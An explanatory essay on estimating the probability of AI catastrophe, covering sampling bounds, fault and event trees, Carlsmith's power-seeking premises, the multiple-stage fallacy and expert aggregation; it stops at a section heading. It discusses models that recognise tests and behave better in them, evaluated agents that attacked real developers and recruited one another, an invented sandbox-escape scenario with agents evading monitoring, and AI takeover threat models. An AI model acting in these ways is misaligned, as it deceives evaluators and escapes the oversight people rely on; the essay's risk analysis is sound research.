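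Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the chance of even one harmful output in a year is below 1 per cent. If the model is used *N* times a year and each use has probability *p* of producing a harmful output, then *pN* has to be below about 0.01. Since *n* clean trials show only that *p* is below 3/*n*, the developer needs *n* to be at least 300*N*, which is equivalent to 300 years of use without a single failure, however many people use the model. No developer can run that many trials for a popular model, so any claim of that strength has to rest on extrapolation or on safeguards outside the model.

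### When use differs from the test

These calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues made this assumption and did not study what happens when it fails. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate can be badly wrong if users word their requests differently from the test inputs.

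A tester can bound the failure rate in use if no input is more than *K* times as likely in use as in the test. Each input that causes a failure is then at most *K* times as likely to come up, so the failure rate in use is at most *K* times the rate in the test. With *K* = 1,000, a bound of one in a million in the test becomes one in a thousand in use. If people can send inputs that could never have come up in the test, *K* is infinite and the test gives no bound.

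For this reason, Wu and Hilton suggested looking for hidden bad behaviour with a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. The dangerous inputs might then be extremely rare in the test, so a tester would need methods that can estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling to measure. The definition of a catastrophic output would also have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

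The measured failure rate will also be too low if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Suppose it recognises a share *s* of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate *r* in other tests and in real use. The tester will then measure a failure rate of (1 − *s*)*r*. If the model recognises 99 per cent of tests, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. If it recognises all of them, even three million trials without a failure give no evidence about the failure rate in real use.

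A model can also behave worse when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. iTnews reported that one agent in AISI's evaluation considered whether its surroundings were real and judged that they probably were. But it still seems to have decided that the real software developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. An agent that believed they were ordinary members of the public might have left them alone, so the rate of bad behaviour measured in a test can be too high as well as too low.

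The formula for a year's use also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share every weakness. Even separately written programs protect imperfectly against shared failures. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several versions brings only "some increase in reliability" over a single one. Identical copies lack that variety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recruited one another, so one agent's failure could lead to another's.

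Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, but a thousand failures at once is practically impossible. Now suppose the copies work in groups of a thousand that either all fail or all behave. The chance of any failure falls to about 0.1 per cent, but any failure involves at least a thousand copies. The average number of failures is one in both cases. When copies tend to fail together, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that something goes wrong and greatly understates the chance that many things go wrong at once. The chance of many simultaneous failures is likely to matter more for a catastrophe.

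### After the harmful output

Much else usually has to happen before a harmful output leads to a catastrophe. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence or keyword. Someone would still have to want to use the information, get the materials, carry out the work and avoid being stopped, and the model might have told that person only what was already available. Wu and Hilton, who studied single tokens, similarly wrote that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long stretches of output or interaction with the outside world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

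AISI's evaluation went further, since its agents took real actions against real targets. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, caused no real-world harm. If we treat the 19 actions as independent trials, the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 per cent on the probability that such an action causes harm. To lower that bound to one in a million, AISI would have to let agents take about three million such actions against real people.

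## Breaking the catastrophe into steps

No AI system has taken over a country, but AI agents have attacked outside organisations during tests, engineers have left connections open, and staff have overlooked warnings. If a catastrophe would require steps like these, we can estimate the probability of each one and combine the estimates. A risk model is a diagram or formula for doing this. Ideally, records will cover some steps and experts will understand others, leaving less to guesswork.

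Breaking a catastrophe into steps can be useful even without numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mapped six kinds of risk from hazard to harm and gave no probabilities. In the pathway for weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model that contains knowledge of how to make them, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Such a map shows where a safeguard could interrupt the pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also gave no probability, and warned that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, an AI system's excellent exam results are weak evidence about whether people could still switch it off.

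### One example, drawn three ways

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and wants to know how likely the agent is to copy itself onto outside computers during a test. The figures in this example are invented.

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An AI agent escapes its sandbox only if it has a way out, *and* it tries to copy itself, *and* the monitoring software misses the attempt. It has a way out if staff left a connection open *or* the sandbox has a flaw it can use. If the probability of an open connection is 1 per cent and that of a usable flaw is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5 per cent. If the agent tries to copy itself in 10 per cent of tests and the software misses 20 per cent of attempts, the probability of an escape is 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 3 in 10,000.

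An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards to the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a way out. The agent may or may not try to use it, the software may or may not stop it, and staff may or may not find and delete the copies afterwards. If staff fail 10 per cent of the time, there are four outcomes:

- the agent doesn't try (90 per cent)
- the software stops it (8 per cent)
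- copies get out and staff delete them (1.8 per cent)
- copies get out and stay out (0.2 per cent).

Multiplying the last figure by the 1.5 per cent chance of a way out gives 3 in 100,000 tests. The event tree shows near misses separately from the disaster, while the fault tree gives only the probability of the one event at its top.

Both calculations assumed that the monitoring software works equally well against every agent. A Bayesian network lets us drop this assumption. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. We can add a variable for how skilled the agent is, with one arrow to whether it tries to escape and another to whether the software misses it. Suppose half of all agents are skilled. A skilled agent tries in 18 per cent of tests and evades the software 35 per cent of the time, while an unskilled one tries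 in 2 per cent and evades it 5 per cent of the time. The averages across all agents are still 10 and 20 per cent, but the chance that an agent both tries to escape and evades the software is now (0.18 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.05)/2, or 3.2 per cent instead of 2. The probability of an escape rises from 3 to 4.8 in 10,000 because the agents most likely to try are also the most likely to evade the software.

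We can also reason backwards through the network. If the company catches an agent trying to escape, and would have noticed the attempt even if the software had missed it, the chance that the agent is skilled rises from 50 to 90 per cent. This raises the chance that the software will miss the agent's next attempt from 20 to about 32 per cent.

### The reactor study of 1975

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The study's analysts wanted to estimate the probability of accidents too rare to count. They began each event tree with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, then considered in turn whether the electric power, the emergency cooling and the containment would work. To get the probability for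 each branch, they drew a fault tree that traced the safety system's failure back to pumps, valves, switches and human errors.

The study relied on the failure rates of ordinary parts, as did the plant models in the commission's later precursor programme. It divided a question that analysts could not answer from records into many smaller ones that they could, at least in part. Later operating experience allowed a rough check of the results.

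Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method will transfer easily to AI, because it assumes people can identify in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption works fairly well for a machine with familiar parts and a limited job. But a language model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. If the agent in the sandbox finds a third way out that nobody thought of, the fault tree has no branch for it, so the calculation treats its probability as zero.

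### Six premises about power

The best-known estimate of this kind for an AI catastrophe comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He split the danger from such systems into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

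| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
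| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion and research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for. He put the second below certainty because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning as a whole. He was least sure how to think about the third. Developers can't directly control what a trained system aims for, but selecting strongly against power-seeking during training might help a lot, and testing might reveal many problems before release.

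For the fourth premise, he expected that smaller accidents would provide warnings and that everyone involved would have good reason to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and thought the least careful developers would put pressure on the others. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the fifth premise still requires a very large step.

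These are degrees of belief, and Carlsmith called them unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result varied from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. Small changes to the premises compound because their six probabilities are multiplied together. Lowering each by a fifth, for example, cuts the total from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent.

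In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He did not list new figures for the premises in the revised report, so readers can't tell which premise he had come to think more likely. The first premise can't explain the whole increase, because even if he were certain that people will build such systems by 2070, the total would rise only to 7.9 per cent.

### Counting the ways to survive

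In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) broke down survival rather than catastrophe. They began with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then described four main ways one of these premises could fail. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban AI research. If extremely powerful systems did arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

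The philosophers compared these protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity survives unless the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first protection fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each of the four protections an even chance of failing gets 1/2⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If she also gave each of Carlsmith's six premises an even chance of being true, she would get 1/2⁶, or 1.6 per cent. She knows equally little in both cases, and much of the difference comes from the number of steps.

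Forgotten possibilities also bias the two estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's figure is too low if he left out a route to catastrophe in which one of his premises is false, while the other figure is too high if there is a way of surviving that fits none of the four stories. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the four-story approach as a reversal of the usual starting point. People normally assume that humanity will continue and look for ways it might end, but here they assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for ways it might be saved.

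Cappelen and colleagues think this places the burden of proof correctly, because people who dismiss the risk also rely on a story about the future, often without examining it. They give reasons to doubt each of the four stories. For instance, a ban would need the agreement of countries that each stand to gain from breaking it. They conclude that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories.

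The confidence required depends on what level of risk counts as significant. To estimate the risk at below 1 per cent, someone who trusts all four protections equally has to give each about a 68 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, which doesn't seem unreasonable. To get below one in a million, she would need about 97 per cent for each, which is much harder to defend. She would also have to allow for the protections failing together, since a government too disorganised to enforce a ban may also be bad at detecting dangerous systems.

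The two estimates also cover very different time spans. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Suppose a ban on dangerous research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year. The ban would have about a 96 per cent chance of lasting from 2026 to 2070, but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues used the long time span to defend their pessimism about AI systems' goals. They argued that even ordinary nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years, and that humans might be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. This argument helps their case over the long run, but gives much less support to a high estimate for this century.

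### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each stage, and therefore about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won. That alone doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was at fault and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy.

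One mistake is to estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones have already happened. According to *the multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Silver probably estimated the later stages by imagining Trump as he was in 2015. He should have imagined a candidate whose months of wins had already shown that Silver's picture of the race was mistaken.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step considered separately has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 per cent, which is 17 times too low. The correct answer is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2, or 26.6 per cent, because once the first step has happened, control is probably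 hard. The second step then has a probability of 82 per cent, the third 89 per cent, and the others about 90 per cent.

Dividing an event into stages can make it look too unlikely, and caution about high probabilities makes this worse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. This implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of then getting through the convention. People who have read about overconfidence might hesitate to give anything 90 per cent. But if they never go that high, they can make almost any event look unlikely by adding more stages.

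Long chains can also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises give only a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He thought such exceptions might add a percentage point or two. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warned against a universal formula that multiplies factors such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access. An AI system may need hardly any autonomy for a person to misuse it, so multiplying by autonomy would make a real danger look negligible.

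None of this makes multiplication wrong. For any three events,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*),

and this is exactly true, however the events are related. Carlsmith replied that a bias in this method does not show that another method is better. Some events really do have many requirements, and someone who estimates the whole thing at once may forget them. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He got a matching answer when he reworded the premises to describe things going well. But by then he was used to his own six premises, and he admitted that this made the check a weak one.

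The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that dividing an event into alternatives can produce the opposite error. If there are 20 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance, the total risk is 18 per cent. Someone who thinks 1 per cent is overconfident and gives each route 3 per cent instead will get 46 per cent. Estimating the small probabilities in a long list of dangers therefore takes as much care as estimating the large ones in a long chain of steps.

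### When every factor is uncertain

Carlsmith used a single number for each premise. Alex Bates, who normally works in health economics, thought it mattered that people disagree so much about these numbers. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates followed Carlsmith's structure but assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, dropped the 2070 deadline, and asked only about AI that gets out of control.

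Multiplying the survey's average answers gives a risk of 18.7 per cent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each multiplied randomly chosen answers, one for each question, so a single result might combine the views of six people. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher. Bates's best estimate was 1.6 per cent.

To see why most results are so low, suppose there are two factors, each equally likely to be 5 or 95 per cent. Each averages 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. But if we draw the factors at random, the product is 0.25 per cent a quarter of the time, 4.75 per cent half the time and 90.25 per cent a quarter of the time. The median, or middle result, is only 4.75 per cent, because a single low factor is enough to make the product low. The mean is still 25 per cent, because the less common high results offset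 the low ones.

Bates's 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, not the mean or median of the simulations. Bates multiplied the odds from all the simulations, took the appropriate root and converted the answer back into a probability. One reader pointed out that the ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65 per cent, about six times as high.

For someone placing a bet, the right average is the ordinary mean. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 2 per cent risk or one with a 50 per cent risk. Out of 1,000 such cases, we should expect 10 catastrophes from the safer worlds and 250 from the more dangerous ones, so the probability is 26 per cent. The odds in the two worlds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent, and someone who bet at those odds would lose money on average.

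The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining forecasts from several equally well-informed people. But Bates's simulations mix different people's answers, so they are not forecasts that anyone made. A person who thinks AI will be hard to align with human intentions may also think it will be hard to contain, and the mixing breaks that connection. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to such correlations. When the survey asked people directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2 per cent, so the low figure comes largely from the method of combining answers.

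Bates cared less about the 1.6 per cent than about the spread. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth spending money to find out which, because the two cases call for different plans. That advice is sound whichever average we use. But if the risk depends on what people do, we can't treat the low-risk and high-risk worlds as fixed, since some AI safety work might move us from one to the other.

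### If the calculation itself is wrong

A risk model can also give a wrong answer because its structure is wrong, however carefully people estimate its inputs. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory may be false, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

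P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a model estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The first part of the formula is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or just under one in a billion. The second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Improving the model until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

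Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the reasoning has a one in a billion chance of being seriously flawed, and a flaw would mean a one in a million chance of disaster. The risk would then be 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but 10²⁵ times larger than Mangano's figure.

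A second safety argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only one time in a million. In the example with the one-in-a-billion model, that would reduce the total risk to about two in a billion. But two teams that learned the same theory and used the same data might easily make the same mistake.

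Model error has a smaller effect on estimates that are already high, and it can move them in either direction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Carlsmith's six premises are a bad way to think about AI. If the risk in that case is 1 per cent, the total falls from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, the total rises to 8.1 per cent. Somebody has to estimate the risk for the case in which the argument fails without relying on the argument itself. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning about very small numbers. A developer who claims that a new system has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe has to be extraordinarily sure of the reasoning behind that claim.

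### The models people are building now

Jackson and colleagues compared the two leading proposals for calculating AI risks, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The team includes developers of both proposals, so the comparison is well informed but not independent. It focuses on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some cases where people lose control of AI.

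Murray and colleagues proposed the scenario-based approach in 2025, with researchers from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. An analyst picks representative scenarios and estimates how often an attack begins, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. The starting level of risk comes from past incidents. Experts then estimate how much an AI model would change each number, based partly on the model's scores in standard tests. A computer combines thousands of random draws from their estimates.

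Barrett and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, that 2 per cent succeed and that each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $30 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the number of attacks per group to six and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage more than doubles, to about $65 million a year, even though each change is fairly modest.

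The starting figures in such a model can come from real attacks, but the link between a test score and a criminal's success rate comes from judgement. The researchers also tried using language models as stand-ins for experts, which is cheaper than asking people. Jackson and colleagues found this promising but noted that using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is circular. Nobody has shown that the resulting estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

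The other proposal, from Jackson and a different group of colleagues, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a preset limit, which could require a company to pause a release or accept an audit. Analysts can include defences as well as attacks in the network, and update its probabilities as test results and incident reports come in. But where data are missing, experts have to supply the probabilities, and there can be very many of them. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

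A third method, Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, is designed to keep analysts from missing important dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it from the methods used for nuclear reactors. Analysts work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace possible paths to harm in both directions. They use written standards to place each risk in a broad band, and record their assumptions. This makes it easier for others to see how they reached a rating, but it doesn't show that events in a given band happen at the rate the band implies.

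Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting for these relationships takes a lot of information, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most models also cover only a few scenarios, so workshop participants thought many of these models in effect give a lower bound on the risk. That is a serious weakness if a regulator wants to know that a system is safe.

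The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there have been no AI catastrophes, and the records of lesser incidents are patchy. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model separately, testing how much the result changes when the uncertain inputs change, and building several models with different assumptions. The yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks might be $10 million in one model and $1 billion in another, yet in both, better monitoring might prevent more of it than better filters would. A company could use that result to decide which to pay for first, but a regulator who had set a limit of $100 million would still not know whether the company was over it.

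## Judging the whole from experience

Many of the numbers in AI risk models still come from somebody's judgement. Carlsmith supplied all six of his probabilities that way. Someone who trusts her judgement might skip the model's steps and estimate the probability of a catastrophe as a whole, much as Leibniz's chess player can see which move is better without calculating. On this view, a probability is a considered degree of belief. She should take account of any counts, records or models she has, but she doesn't need a list of equal cases to give one.

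The numbers people give still have to follow the rules of probability. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, each showed that degrees of belief that break these rules commit a person to bets that lose money whatever happens.

### Bets that always lose

Suppose Anna is 30 per cent confident that there will be an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 80 per cent confident that there won't be. A ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens is worth £30 to her, and a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't is worth £80. A bookmaker sells her both for £110. Exactly one of them will pay, so she is certain to lose £10. If her figures were 30 and 60 per cent, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for £90 and she would pay out £100 on one of them, again losing £10. She avoids a certain loss only if the two figures add up to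 100 per cent.

Inconsistencies are harder to spot when the questions come up separately. Suppose Anna tells one survey that the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 10 per cent, and a month later tells another that the chance by 2100 is 5 per cent. She should then be willing to buy a £100 ticket on 2050 for £10 and sell a £100 ticket on 2100 for £5, which leaves her £5 down. She stays £5 down if no catastrophe happens by 2100, because neither ticket pays, and also if one happens by 2050, because the two payments cancel out. If the catastrophe comes between the two dates, only the ticket she sold pays, and she loses £105. Similar bets, including some that the bookmaker calls off if a condition fails, show that her beliefs must also obey the multiplication rule Carlsmith used for his premises.

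The argument requires only consistency. If Boris gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 per cent and Clara gives it 90 per cent, no bookmaker can be sure of taking money from either of them, as long as each person's other beliefs are consistent with that number. New evidence may not bring them into agreement quickly. Suppose they both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If both respond correctly, Boris's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1 per cent, and Clara's go from 9:1 to 90:1, or about 99 per cent.

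Bets are also a poor way to measure beliefs about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Someone certain that humanity will die out by 2050 should pay nothing for a ticket that pays when it does. A loan avoids this problem. A sceptic lends a worried person £100 in 2026, and the borrower repays a larger sum in 2050 if both are still alive. At 3 per cent annual interest, the fair repayment would be £203 with no risk of extinction and £254 with a 20 per cent risk. But how much the borrower will agree to repay also depends on how badly she needs the money, which could easily matter more than her opinion of AI.

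### Insurers without statistics

Merchants in Mediterranean ports were buying insurance on ships and cargoes by the fourteenth century, long before anyone had statistics on shipwrecks. The underwriter, who promised to pay if the ship was lost, had to set a price for a single voyage. He could consider the season, the route, the state of the ship, the reputation of its master and any news of pirates or war. If he charged £6 to insure £100 of cargo and expected to at least break even, he was in effect judging that the chance of a total loss was no more than 6 per cent.

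Experience and competition limited the errors in these judgements. Suppose an underwriter insures 200 voyages a year for £100 each and charges 6 per cent, collecting £1,200. If 5 per cent of the ships sink, he pays out £1,000 and makes a profit. If 9 per cent sink, he pays out £1,800 and loses £600, which he can see without knowing why ships sink. If he charges far too much, merchants can go to a rival or sail uninsured. Premiums also had to cover the underwriter's costs and profit, so they were never pure probabilities, but they could not stay very far from the real rate of loss for long.

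An insurer could underprice the risk of an AI catastrophe for decades without the mistake becoming apparent. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent a year and the insurer charges as if it were 0.1 per cent. There is an 82 per cent chance that 20 years will pass without a catastrophe, and during that time the insurer would collect premiums, pay no claims and look like a better judge of the risk than competitors who charged more. Marine insurance shows that people can put useful prices on single events without a table of frequencies, but marine insurers had seen many ships leave port and soon found out which ones came back.

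### A number for something that happens once

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities to events that will happen only once, if at all. Its first argument is that percentages are clearer than words. Suppose experts find that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but these are not equally unlikely, and we would soon need a long list of phrases to tell them apart. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 per cent chance of reaching Mars than for a 25 per cent chance, but "unlikely" could mean either.

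He also answered the complaint that giving a precise-looking number implies more knowledge than anyone has. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that we suspect is biased if we have no idea which way. The figure describes the balance between the outcomes but not how much we know about them, which anyone can ask about separately.

That is right for a single bet, but how much we know affects what we should do next. If a coin we know is fair lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of another head is still 50 per cent. If we began by thinking every possible bias was equally likely, Laplace's rule now gives 11/12, or 92 per cent. Similarly, two people might both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, one after years of study and the other after a minute's thought. A government deciding whether to act now or pay for more research would want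 to know which of them was likely to change their mind.

Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they say a president has a 17 per cent chance of being impeached. Things they call 17 per cent likely happen about 17 per cent of the time, he says, and they revise their numbers sensibly when news arrives. An oil trader who used their figure would do better in the long run than one who picked a number at random. Alexander thinks it would be odd to accept all this and still refuse to call the figure a probability.

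We have reason to trust Samotsvety on impeachments because people can compare its forecasts on political questions with what happened. Relying on its figure for an AI catastrophe means assuming that the same skill carries over to an event unlike any the team has been tested on. It may carry over in part, since someone who is good at noticing missing evidence in politics is probably better than average at noticing it elsewhere. But the team has no record on such events comparable to an oil trader's long run of profits.

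Critics sometimes complain that people cite a famous scientist's probability instead of giving an argument. Alexander replied that saying the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a global AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because it points to arguments that convinced someone who knows the subject. The comparison would be stronger if AI researchers agreed as much as climatologists do. When well-informed people give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, the figure quoted depends mostly on who was asked.

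Finally, he argued that somebody who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. People find this absurd because they do know something. For instance, most technologies haven't destroyed the world, but AI seems more dangerous than a new kitchen tool. We should weigh what we know and report the resulting probability.

The advice is good, but 50 per cent isn't a safe place to start. In one of Scott Alexander's examples, someone sorts the outcomes of an unknown process into two groups and secretly decides which to call "heads". 50 per cent is reasonable there because the labels are arbitrary, but the labels "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" aren't. Suppose we know nothing about three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but permanently without control, or people stay in control. Anyone who therefore gives each outcome 50 per cent will pay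 £50 for a ticket on each that pays £100 if it happens, spending £150 when only one ticket can pay out. A person can reject 50 per cent as a starting point without insisting that all probabilities are frequencies. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* responds to all five of his arguments, and its hosts say they aren't defending frequentism as a philosophy.

### Asking more than one person

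A survey is the simplest way to collect judgements, and it is quick, but the answers depend on who replies and how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. According to a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The example probabilities they saw may have caused some of the difference. An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but expected it to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. Even if the format changed estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, an estimate of 5 per cent could become about one in 20,000.

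A more careful approach is to test the experts before using their answers. In the classical method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, each expert answers some questions whose answers the analyst already knows but the expert doesn't. The expert gives a low and a high value for each quantity, chosen so that the truth should fall outside that range one time in ten. If it falls outside on five questions out of ten, the expert gets almost no weight, because someone whose ranges really missed one time in ten would do that badly in only about one in 600 such tests. Experts who do well get more weight if their ranges are also narrow, since a range wide enough to include everything is useless even though it contains the truth.

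The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. If an engineer can estimate how often existing pumps fail, it makes sense to ask her about a new pump. For AI, an analyst could ask experts to predict how next year's models will score on an exam, or how many security incidents companies will report. Accurate answers would be a reason to trust an expert about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust that expert about whether very capable AI systems would try to take control.

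Somebody then has to combine the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 13.2 per cent. As odds, the answers are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean, the kind of average Bates used, is about 1 to 28, or 3.5 per cent.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
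| 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest answer rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

If the most confident sceptic on the panel of five says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by three quarters. If anyone says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think. The median is the same whether the sceptic says one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. The headlines "experts put the risk at 13 per cent" and "experts put the risk at 3.5 per cent" could therefore both come from the same five people on the same day.

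No average is right for every panel. As with the bet on two possible worlds, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice if we think one of the five is right and have no idea which. But if each person knows something different, any average can be too close to the odds they started from. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1 to 9, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Both now say 2 to 9, or 18 per cent, so any average of their answers is also 18 per cent. Someone who had seen both would say 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.

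### The tournament of 2022

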